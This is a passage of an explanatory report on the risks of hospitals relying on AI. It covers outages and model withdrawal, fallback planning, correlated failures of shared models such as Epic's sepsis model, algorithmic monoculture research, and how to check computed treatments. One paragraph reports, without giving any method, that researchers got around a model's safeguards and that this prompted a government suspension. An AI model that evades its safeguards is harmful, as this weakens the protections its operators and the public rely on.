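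This result was not certain in advance. McGlave and colleagues point out that American hospitals often overtreat, so a week of less treatment might have done no harm, and that many attacks cause little or no disruption. The increase in deaths was largest in severe attacks and among Black patients.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's estimate as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. That is a small total for a country the size of the United States. The claims cover only traditional Medicare, so the estimate leaves out younger patients and those in private Medicare plans.

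Neighbouring hospitals kept the toll down. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, with no sign of higher mortality among their own. But Straw and colleagues cite a smaller study by Pham and colleagues of hospitals next to one under attack, where the share of people surviving a cardiac arrest with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The two findings are compatible, since cardiac arrests are a tiny part of a hospital's admissions and few happen during a single attack.

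National totals can hide this kind of local damage. WannaCry, a ransomware program, infected more than 80 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) in 2017, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in total activity across all hospital trusts during the week of the attack, but admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%.

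To find out which patients suffer most, Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks and searched Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. Some of the patients at risk had conditions in which minutes matter, such as strokes and major injuries. Others, such as people with diabetes or cancer, relied on digital systems for continuing treatment and could decline quickly without it.

Several cases in the review resemble the loss of an AI-computed treatment. Intensive care units often leave dose calculations to computers, which raises the risk of medication errors when the computers stop. Cancer doctors who lost their cloud-based chemotherapy platforms had to reconstruct doses from memory. On Reddit, people with diabetes described losing access to their glucose sensors. The review lists 316 harms, but 184 of them come from Reddit posts that nobody could check against medical records,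 so the list helps to identify vulnerable patients but cannot be used to estimate how often they are harmed.

### How an AI system can be withdrawn

A hospital can also lose an AI system without any technical fault, if the supplier, a court or a government decides to stop it.

| Cause | Likely warning | Does the same system come back? | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | None | Usually, in hours or days | A manual procedure that staff can start at once |
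| Safety or legal suspension | Little or none | Perhaps, with changes | A substitute that the hospital has already tested |
| Retirement of a model | Often weeks or months | No | Time and staff to test the successor |
| Insolvency | Sometimes none | Only if a buyer continues it | Rights to the software, spare parts and patient data |
| Price or licence change | Depends on the contract | Yes, for customers who can pay and still qualify | Contract terms on price and permitted use |

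In June 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported getting around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time, so the company cut off everyone. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

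Anthropic mentions no effect on hospitals or patients in its account of the suspension, and no report of one seems to have come out since. That is weak evidence that suspensions are harmless, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order and hardly any clinic could have come to depend on it. Suspending a model that medical products had used for a year would be a much stronger test.

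OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. A pause in training does not by itself remove a model that a hospital already uses, and there seems to be no public report that the pause affected health users.

Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic also added a safety filter that wrongly blocks more harmless coding requests than before and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter is meant to stop cyberattacks, so clinical questions would rarely trigger it, but a hospital would have to test that. Subscribers on several plans could use the restored model within their normal allowance for one week, after which they had to buy credits.

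Legal restrictions could block some hospital staff from using an AI tool even while it stays online. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, warns that companies with an export-controlled model built into their tools may have to keep foreign employees from using it. Many hospitals employ foreign doctors and nurses, who could lose access under such a restriction.

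A company's insolvency can be worst for patients who have its product implanted in their bodies. A hospital can buy another program to read scans, but a patient with an unsupported implant may have to choose between living with it and having surgery to remove it. Second Sight, a US company, made the Argus retinal implants, which give some blind people limited sight by sending signals from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes in the eye. The company stopped making them in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. Strickland and Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that more than 350 people had its implants and could no longer count on repairs or replacements. The implants were not AI systems, but patients with an AI-controlled implant would also depend on its maker for repairs and replacements, and might need software updates as well.

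### A worked example: mammography without its AI

Even an outage that harms nobody on the day can leave a long queue. Suppose that a breast-screening programme adopts AI, which cuts its human reading work by 44.2%, as in the MASAI trial, and then reduces its staff to match. It keeps 10% more readers than it needs on a normal day. The calculation assumes that:

- the same number of women come every day, and every reading takes the same time;
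- without the AI, two radiologists read every scan, as before;
- the programme has no overtime or temporary staff;
- once the AI returns, the programme uses it on the backlog too.

Let one day's work under double reading equal 1.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work with AI | 1 − 0.442 | 0.558 |
| Staff needed without AI, as a multiple of the staff that AI-supported work requires | 1 ÷ 0.558 | about 1.8 |
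| Work that staff can do in a day, with 10% to spare | 1.1 × 0.558 | 0.614 |
| Share of the day's scans left unread | 1 − 0.614 | 0.386 |
| Work needed to read those scans once the AI is back | 0.386 × 0.558 | 0.215 |
| Spare capacity each day once the AI is back | 0.1 × 0.558 | 0.056 |
| Days to clear one day's backlog | 0.215 ÷ 0.056 | about 3.9 |

Each day without AI therefore takes about four days to clear, and an outage of ten working days would take almost eight working weeks. The clearing time depends heavily on spare capacity. With 5% to spare, each lost day takes more than eight days to clear, with 20% it takes less than two, and with none the backlog never clears. If the programme double-read the backlog instead of relying on the restored AI, each lost day would take about seven days to clear.

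Each woman's wait can be short even when the programme takes a long time to recover. If it reads scans in the order they arrive, nobody waits more than about four extra working days after a ten-day outage, which screening can tolerate. An emergency department with the same staffing would have nearly four in ten of the day's scans unread by evening, including some that show bleeds or broken necks.

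The programme could also stop the queue from growing by temporarily reading most scans once instead of twice. Its readers can manage about 1.2 readings per scan, enough to read every scan once and roughly a quarter of them twice. The programme would miss some cancers that double reading would have found, so doctors should decide beforehand which women get the second reading.

### What a working fallback needs

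Staff must be able to reach the instructions when the network is down. Straw and colleagues report that hospitals under cyberattack lost the intranet pages that held their protocols for urgent conditions, so at least one copy has to be on paper or on a computer that works without the network. *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* recommends several independent communication channels, because an attack can disable record systems and wireless networks at the same time. When call alarms failed at one hospital, nurses gave patients bells and whistles to call for help.

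When an AI system that calculates doses stops, staff need more than instructions, because each dose is specific to the patient. In some cyberattacks, radiotherapy departments lost their records of the doses patients had already received. A fallback would need a recent offline copy of each patient's current dose and the data used to calculate it, as well as a simpler method that staff can apply by hand, even if the result is less precise.

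The hospital also needs people to do the extra work. To keep up with double reading, the mammography programme would need about 60% more readers than it employs, even after using its spare capacity. Radiologists who normally do other work could fill in if they still read enough mammograms to stay competent. In the ransomware studies, neighbouring hospitals could take in displaced patients because their own systems were running, which might not be true if they all used the same AI. Straw and colleagues also cite a finding that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals under attack than for urban ones.

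Hospitals can rehearse their backup procedures to see whether they work. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, discovered problems with its paper procedures during the CrowdStrike outage, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. A planned drill is a safer way to find such problems. A department that uses an AI tool could switch it off for a shift, with extra staff on hand, and record how many patients staff treated, how long each took and what went wrong.

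Managers also need triage rules before an outage. One cancer service wrote its rules during an attack, when visits for drug infusions had dropped by 63%. Straw and colleagues report that it ranked patients by how soon an organ might fail and how much pain they were in. Writing the rules in advance gives doctors time to debate them and patients a chance to object.

Restarting the system also takes care. In the AHA survey, 60% of hospitals expected to need between two weeks and three months to return to normal after Change's full service resumed. Staff first have to enter their paper notes, because software that predicts a patient's risk would otherwise use a record with several days missing. They should also check which version of the software was restored and test it on past cases with known answers before relying on it.

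### Whether hospitals have one

ECRI ranked hospitals' unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among its health technology hazards for 2026. That ranking is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, but hospitals' own accounts also suggest they are unprepared. During the Change outage, 81% of responding hospitals told AHA that their workarounds were only somewhat successful, and another 11% said they had not worked.

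There is also little research on which fallbacks are safe. *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack* (Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues, 2026) examines a hospital that returned to paper prescriptions, and notes that little is known about what keeps prescribing safe in psychiatric hospitals when electronic systems fail.

There seems to be no survey of how many hospitals have rehearsed working without an AI tool. Managers would learn far more about their own hospital's readiness from a recent drill than from an untested written plan.

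## How does one model's error reach many patients at once?

If hundreds of hospitals use the same AI system, a fault in it reaches patients in all of them. Staff notice quickly when the system stops, but they may go on using it for months if it keeps running with a fault.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Hospitals that share a model do not necessarily harm more patients in an average year than hospitals that each have their own. Sharing mainly changes how the harm falls over time. The variance, a standard measure of how far a number swings around its average, shows the difference:

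Var(X) = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

- X is the number of hospitals that have a serious fault in a given year.
- n is the number of hospitals.
- p is each hospital's chance of a serious fault in that year.
- r is the correlation between the faults of any two hospitals. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

The part before the square brackets is the variance if hospitals fail independently, and the part inside accounts for their tendency to fail together. Each hospital has n − 1 others that may fail alongside it, so even a small correlation matters when there are many hospitals.

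Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a serious hidden fault, and each fault affects 1,000 patients. The expected number of patients affected is 100 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,000 a year, whether or not the hospitals share a model.

| | Separate models (r = 0) | Partly shared (r = 0.1) | One shared model (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected patients affected per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
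| Variance of the number of failing hospitals | 0.99 | 10.8 | 99 |
| Chance that no hospital fails in a year | 37% | 43% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail in the same year | about 1 in 13 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If 100 hospitals share one model, a fault affects all of them in one year in a hundred, reaching 100,000 patients. Ten or more of those hospitals would have faults together less than once in ten million years if they used separate models.

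The middle column represents hospitals whose products differ but share a component. The variance alone does not determine the chance of an extreme year, so the column assumes that in one year in ten, on average, the shared component makes either every hospital fail or none, and that in other years they fail independently. Removing nine-tenths of the correlation makes the disaster one-tenth as likely, but still more than 10,000 times as likely as with fully separate models.

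The expected harm is the same in every column, but a health service may still prefer frequent small failures. It can re-examine 1,000 patients far more easily than 100,000. Separate failures are also easier to spot, because a hospital with more sepsis deaths than its neighbours has a reason to investigate. If they all have the same fault, none stands out. However, with separate models at least one hospital has a fault in 63% of years, and each hospital has to find its own faults.

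### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model was a real case of a shared fault. Epic released it in 2018 as part of its record system, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. They had good reason to want such a tool, since early treatment of sepsis saves lives, an international guideline strongly recommends screening hospital patients for it, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis results. Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

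In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

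The Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It therefore correctly flagged about two stays in every 100, while seven in every 100 involved sepsis. This is consistent with the finding, reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients.

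Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, not made a mistake in its analysis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. When the Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted, much of the model's apparent accuracy disappeared.

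Sánchez treats the case as one of a model that decayed unnoticed in routine use. Singh's explanation suggests instead that the fault was there from the start. If so, a hospital that watched only for a decline could have missed it.

The Michigan study didn't measure how many patients the model harmed. When the model fails to flag a sick patient, the failure does harm only if staff also miss the illness or treat it later than they would have with an alert. The alerts on healthy patients took up staff time, but the study doesn't show what other care that time displaced.

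The hospitals all had the same model, but it performed worse at some than at others. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that version 1 used fixed weights, so hospitals could not retrain it on their own patients. Even so, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 and attributed almost none of the variation between results to chance. The correlation between errors at hospitals with the same model can therefore be well below 1, because the same flaw does more damage with some patients and working practices than with others.

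Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with version 1 running silently alongside. Version 2 had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

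Version 2 still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The score at which it caught 60% of cases varied by health system, from 14 out of 100 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a single national alarm threshold would have suited few hospitals.

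The newer figures may somewhat overstate how well version 2 performs, because hospitals were already acting on its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. The study did not test whether version 2 saves lives.

Epic's repair also spread slowly. By August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released version 2, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

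### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A model can also fail everywhere it is used while doing exactly what it was built to do. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as more contact with nurses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

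Cost was a poor stand-in for need because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people are equally ill with diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would put the first person well ahead in the queue for help.

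In patients' records, the researchers found that Black patients had more chronic illness than white patients with the same risk score, so they had to be sicker to qualify for the same help. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but the quantity it predicted was biased. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a measure that included health as well as cost, the disparity became much smaller.

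Sánchez calls this type of error "proxy-label misspecification", and it is hard to catch with an ordinary accuracy check. A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found good agreement. Switching to a rival product would have helped only if that product predicted something other than cost. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness because it used billing codes and doctors' orders as proxies for the illness.

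### Drift, silent updates and corrupted data

An accurate model can become inaccurate when the conditions in which it is used change, which engineers call drift. Lipskiy and Flowerday list changes in the mix of patients, in how staff code and document care, and in how people use the software. Many such changes are local and tend to affect one hospital at a time, but a new national coding rule or a new infection could affect every copy of the model at once.

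A model may also have learned patterns that were true only at certain hospitals. Lipskiy and Flowerday describe a pneumonia detector, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had learned hospital-specific features of X-rays and differences in how common pneumonia was at each site. It performed differently at other hospitals, and every copy of a model like this has the same flaw.

Silent updates can make failures at different hospitals happen closer together. If a supplier changes a model or its alarm threshold for all customers on the same night, hospitals that had no fault the day before may all have one in the morning. A supplier can reduce this risk by sending the update to a few hospitals first and waiting before sending it to the rest.

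Corrupted training data can cause the same error in products that look separate, such as those of two companies that trained on the same public dataset. The data may be wrong by accident or because somebody tampered with them. A model's average accuracy can remain high if the error affects only a few unusual patients.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, calculate how much it helps to train models on separate data. If a newly trained model has a chance q of getting a particular patient wrong, then k models trained on k independent datasets will all get that patient wrong with a chance of q to the power of k. For three models and a q of 10%, that chance is one in 1,000. If the models train on the same dataset, the chance can stay close to 10%.

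One reason is that training data can leave out whole groups of patients. If a group makes up a share s of the population, a random dataset of N people includes no one from that group with probability (1 − s)^N. For a condition that affects one person in 1,000, a dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one who has it. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the smaller dataset includes no one with the condition, training ten models on it would not help, because they would all lack examples of it. Repeated training does help when the error comes from random choices within the training procedure, as Cohen and colleagues show.

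### Algorithmic monoculture and its critics

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times, whereas the crop analogy suggests that everyone gets better decisions in normal times in exchange for a small risk of disaster.

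In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires last usually gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get a fresh opinion on who is best among the people left. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the fresh opinion is worth more on average when the evaluator and the algorithm are equally accurate, and they show that common models of ranking satisfy this condition.

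They then make the algorithm gradually more accurate until the last firm would do equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. At that point, the two firms together would still do better if both used human evaluators, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm does best by using it, whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than they would with human evaluators. A nearly perfect algorithm would not cause this problem, since both firms would then hire the best people available.

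Raghavan later took a more favourable view of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that some common objections to it fail and that the others are not decisive. Critics fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many algorithms the firms use, though using different algorithms may change which people are left out.

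They take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms bring more information to a decision. They respond that everyone could share an "ensemble" that combines many algorithms. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They accept that building such an ensemble may be impractical, and that real algorithms tend to make overlapping mistakes, which reduces the advantage of having several.

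According to one result, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the market reaches when firms can choose between shared and independent information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in its hiring model. A limit of that size would not be very reassuring in medicine, where losing half the achievable benefit could mean many deaths.

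### From hiring to medicine

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, and their argument about a fixed number of jobs does not carry over to diagnosis, because missing one woman's cancer does not make another patient more likely to be diagnosed. They acknowledge that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, candidates would have a better chance of being hired if the firms used different algorithms. They dismiss this case for hiring because it implies extra jobs, but it describes diagnosis quite well. A patient who seeks a second opinion has a better chance of a correct diagnosis if the second hospital uses a different model from the first.

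The argument does apply to rationed care, such as places in a care-management programme. A programme with 500 places helps 500 people under any algorithm. But who gets those places still matters, and the algorithm that predicted cost gave them to healthier people while sicker Black patients missed out.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is also less worrying in medicine, because the firms they study compete for the same candidates, while hospitals that diagnose different patients do not compete in this way. If a shared model is more accurate at each hospital than the model it replaces, the average patient gets a more accurate diagnosis. The remaining drawbacks are that the hospitals can fail together and that patients lose a useful second opinion.

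Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling, and it seems to carry over well to medicine. Suppose an algorithm recommends whichever of two drugs has worked better so far. If the better drug does badly by chance in its first few patients, a shared algorithm may drop it everywhere, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. Separate algorithms that learn from separate patients each have a chance to discover the better drug. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared algorithm is more likely to fail to identify the better option.

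This danger is smaller in hiring because two firms cannot employ the same person, so some have to try candidates further down the list. Medicine lacks that limit because every hospital can prescribe the same drug, but it has other protections. Randomised trials deliberately test treatments that do not yet look best, and Hedden and Raghavan note that a shared algorithm can still learn enough if some people don't strictly follow its recommendations.

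### The case for sharing

Sharing a model between hospitals can reduce the total harm, which may matter more than how the harm is spread. If a shared model halved each hospital's yearly chance of a serious fault to 0.5%, the expected number of patients affected in the example would fall from 1,000 to 500. Small hospitals may gain the most, since few could build and test a good model themselves.

The most widely shared model is not always the best. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that version 2 of Epic's sepsis model generally scores lower than the published results for several others, though it does better than the simple clinical scores many hospitals use.

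Hospitals that share a model can also pool their results. If an error affects one patient in 10,000, a hospital that treats 20,000 a year will have about two cases, which could be mistaken for bad luck. One hundred such hospitals would together have about 200. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than on the interaction of many. The Michigan study supports the general point, because one research team warned hundreds of hospitals about a model they all used.

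When hospitals share a model, one repair can help all of them. A hospital with its own model would have had to find and correct the flaw in its definition of sepsis itself, while Epic could correct it for all its customers. Hospitals benefit only if they install the repair, however, and some organisations stayed on version 1. Automatic updates would solve that problem but would also carry any new fault to every hospital at once.

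### Would more suppliers help?

Suppose the 100 hospitals are split equally among four suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault in any year. All 100 hospitals would fail together only once in 100 million years. But about once every 25 years, one supplier would have a fault and its 25 hospitals would fail. Compared with using a single supplier, the large failures would be a quarter of the size and about four times as frequent. This is better if the health service can cope with 25 failing hospitals but not with 100.

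Real suppliers are unlikely to be fully independent, and research suggests that language models' errors overlap a lot. When two models both get a four-option exam question wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they picked at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a baseline estimate of about 60%. Models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often, so choosing a different company would have reduced the overlap very little. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

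Models' errors overlapped even more in a test on law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The ensembles in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations did better because their members made independent errors. A simple vote also gives weak models as much weight as strong ones.

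Different models can give the same wrong answer with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared tended to be high-confidence. The sample was small and exploratory, and some of the overlap was not statistically significant.

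Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excessive. Two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam, and models may do the same. When the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

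Jo and colleagues' method can also hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them got wrong merely looked hard, so the models seemed unrelated. The similarity appeared when they added models from other companies. They conclude that any measurement of monoculture depends on what the analyst counts as independence and on which models are compared.

A second model is less likely to be right when the first is wrong if both tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second is right in 90% of the cases that the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is right in only 45% of them. Models may fail together because they had similar training or because the case is hard. The cause makes no difference to the patient, but it affects which remedy a hospital should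 choose. A supplier with different training data may help with errors that come from training, but a case that is hard for every model needs better evidence, such as another scan or a biopsy.

These studies used exam questions rather than patients' records, and language models rather than programs that read scans, so the exact rates may not apply in a hospital. They still give hospitals reason to test two products on the same difficult cases before relying on one to check the other. Using several suppliers should protect best against faults specific to one company, such as a bad update, provided the products do not all run on the same foundation model. It offers much less protection against mistakes that several companies can make independently, such as using cost to measure need.

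## Who can check a treatment computed for a single patient?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's "no fracture" label can usually find out whether the bone is broken by looking at the X-ray again, ordering another scan or seeing how the arm heals. A computed treatment is harder to verify because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different dose. A patient who dies after getting the dose the software recommended might have died on any dose, and one who recovers might have gone home a week earlier on another.

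Researchers usually check a treatment by comparing groups of similar patients. But the more closely a treatment fits one person, the fewer similar patients there are. Hospitals can expose a faulty diagnostic model by pooling the diagnoses it missed, but when only one patient has received a treatment plan, there are no other results to combine with theirs.

The plan may also rest on more information than a clinician can weigh. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used records with 47 characteristics and measurements for each sepsis patient, summarised in four-hour blocks. A doctor who sees a dose derived from such a record can tell whether it looks unusual, but she can't redo the calculation in her head. She may also accept the dose without checking it, because of automation bias.

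### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and too much injected insulin can be as dangerous as too little. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes. A controller predicts how glucose will change, and a pump delivers insulin without anyone's approval. With most products, the wearer still enters the amount of carbohydrate in each meal.

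A simple version of the mealtime calculation is:

dose = C ÷ R + (G − T) ÷ F − A

- C is the carbohydrate in the meal, and R is the amount that one unit of insulin covers.
- G is the glucose reading, and T is the target.
- F is how far one unit lowers glucose.
- A is the insulin still active from earlier doses.

Suppose the wearer is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate and one unit of insulin covers 10 g. The sensor reads 12 mmol/L, the target is 6, one unit lowers glucose by 2, and 1.5 units are still active. The dose is 6 + 3 − 1.5 = 7.5 units. If the sensor is wrong and the true level is 8, the right dose is only 5.5 units. The two extra units would eventually take glucose to about 2 mmol/L, low enough to make a person lose consciousness.

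Commercial controllers are more complex than this formula, and many stop the pump when they predict low glucose. But if the sensor still reads 4 mmol/L too high, it will show an ideal 6 when the true level is 2. A fingerprick test is an independent check because it measures blood glucose with a different device. Someone who is asleep can't do one, so the pump also needs a fixed limit on how much insulin it can deliver in a given time, whatever the sensor reads.

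No clinician could approve every dose, because the controller gets a reading every five minutes and may adjust the insulin up to 288 times a day. Clinicians instead review a few weeks of readings and change settings such as R and F. This works because glucose responds within hours and the same person has many similar days. If a new setting causes low glucose on most nights, the clinician can change it back and see whether the lows stop. The patient's earlier weeks provide much of the comparison that other treatments lack.

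### Radiotherapy planning

Radiotherapy software calculates how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing the organs around it. The patient has a CT scan, and a doctor outlines the tumour and the organs at risk, often by correcting outlines that an AI program has drafted. The doctor then prescribes a dose for the tumour and limits for the organs. The software searches for the beam directions, shapes and intensities that best meet those instructions. The resulting plan can include thousands of positions for the metal leaves that shape the beam, too many for a person to check by eye.

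Physicists check the dose that a radiotherapy plan will produce. They enter the machine settings into a second program, which calculates the dose independently, and if the two results differ by more than a few per cent, they investigate why. For complex plans, they also run the treatment on a block of plastic or water, instead of the patient, and measure the dose with detectors in the block. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends that at least 95% of the measured points agree with the plan. A point agrees if its dose is within 3% of the planned dose, if the planned dose appears within 2 mm of it, or if a score combining the two errors is small enough.

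These checks can detect a wrong calculation or a machine that does not deliver the plan, but not a wrong outline. If the doctor left out part of the tumour, the two programs' results would match but the dose would miss that part, so a second doctor has to review the outlines. The second program is also not fully independent if it uses the same measurements of the machine's beam as the first, because a fault in them would affect both results.

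#### The Panama accident

An accident at Panama's National Oncology Institute in 2000–2001 shows what can happen when staff skip these checks. The hospital used planning software, which was not AI, to calculate how long each patient should spend under the beam of a cobalt machine. The software accepted up to four shielding blocks, the pieces of metal that protect healthy tissue, but doctors wanted a fifth for some patients with pelvic cancers.

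In August 2000, staff got round the limit by entering several blocks as one shape with a hole in it. The software accepted the shape without a warning. It calculated the correct treatment time when staff traced the outlines in one direction, but about twice the correct time when they traced them in another. Around the end of the year, doctors noticed unusually persistent diarrhoea in some patients. Physicists did not link the diarrhoea to the calculation until March 2001.

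The hospital had overexposed 28 patients. Eight had died by the time experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated that spring, and the experts judged that radiation had probably caused five of the deaths. They concluded that staff had adopted the new way of entering blocks without first calculating a treatment time by hand or measuring the dose in a tank of water to test it. Either test would have revealed a doubled dose. Running the same program again with the same drawing would have given the same wrong time.

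### Drug doses learned from old records

Sepsis treatment has no equivalent of the prescribed radiation dose. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) but disagree about the right balance. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, at over 40% and notes that even the standard blood-pressure target is in doubt. An algorithm that learned the best balance from thousands of past patients could therefore save many lives.

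The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The software divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. For each state, it suggested doses of fluid and noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor.

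It learned these doses by reinforcement learning, a method in which an algorithm searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. The version of the problem that Gottesman and colleagues describe has five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible treatments in each block. The reward is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. The algorithm learns a rule, called a policy, that assigns a treatment to each state.

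*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that, in the first results, patients in the test data died less often when their doses matched the algorithm's. It concludes that dosing of this kind "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians". *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that such models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

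The evidence did not justify that much confidence. No doctor in the test data had seen the algorithm's advice. Some had happened to give similar doses, and their patients may have been less ill to begin with. Suppose a useless program recommended the same moderate dose for everyone. Doctors give the sickest patients the highest doses, so the patients most likely to die would receive doses far above the recommendation. Mortality would then rise with distance from the recommended dose. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an earlier sepsis project by Raghu and colleagues that relied on a similar comparison.

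#### How many records match the policy

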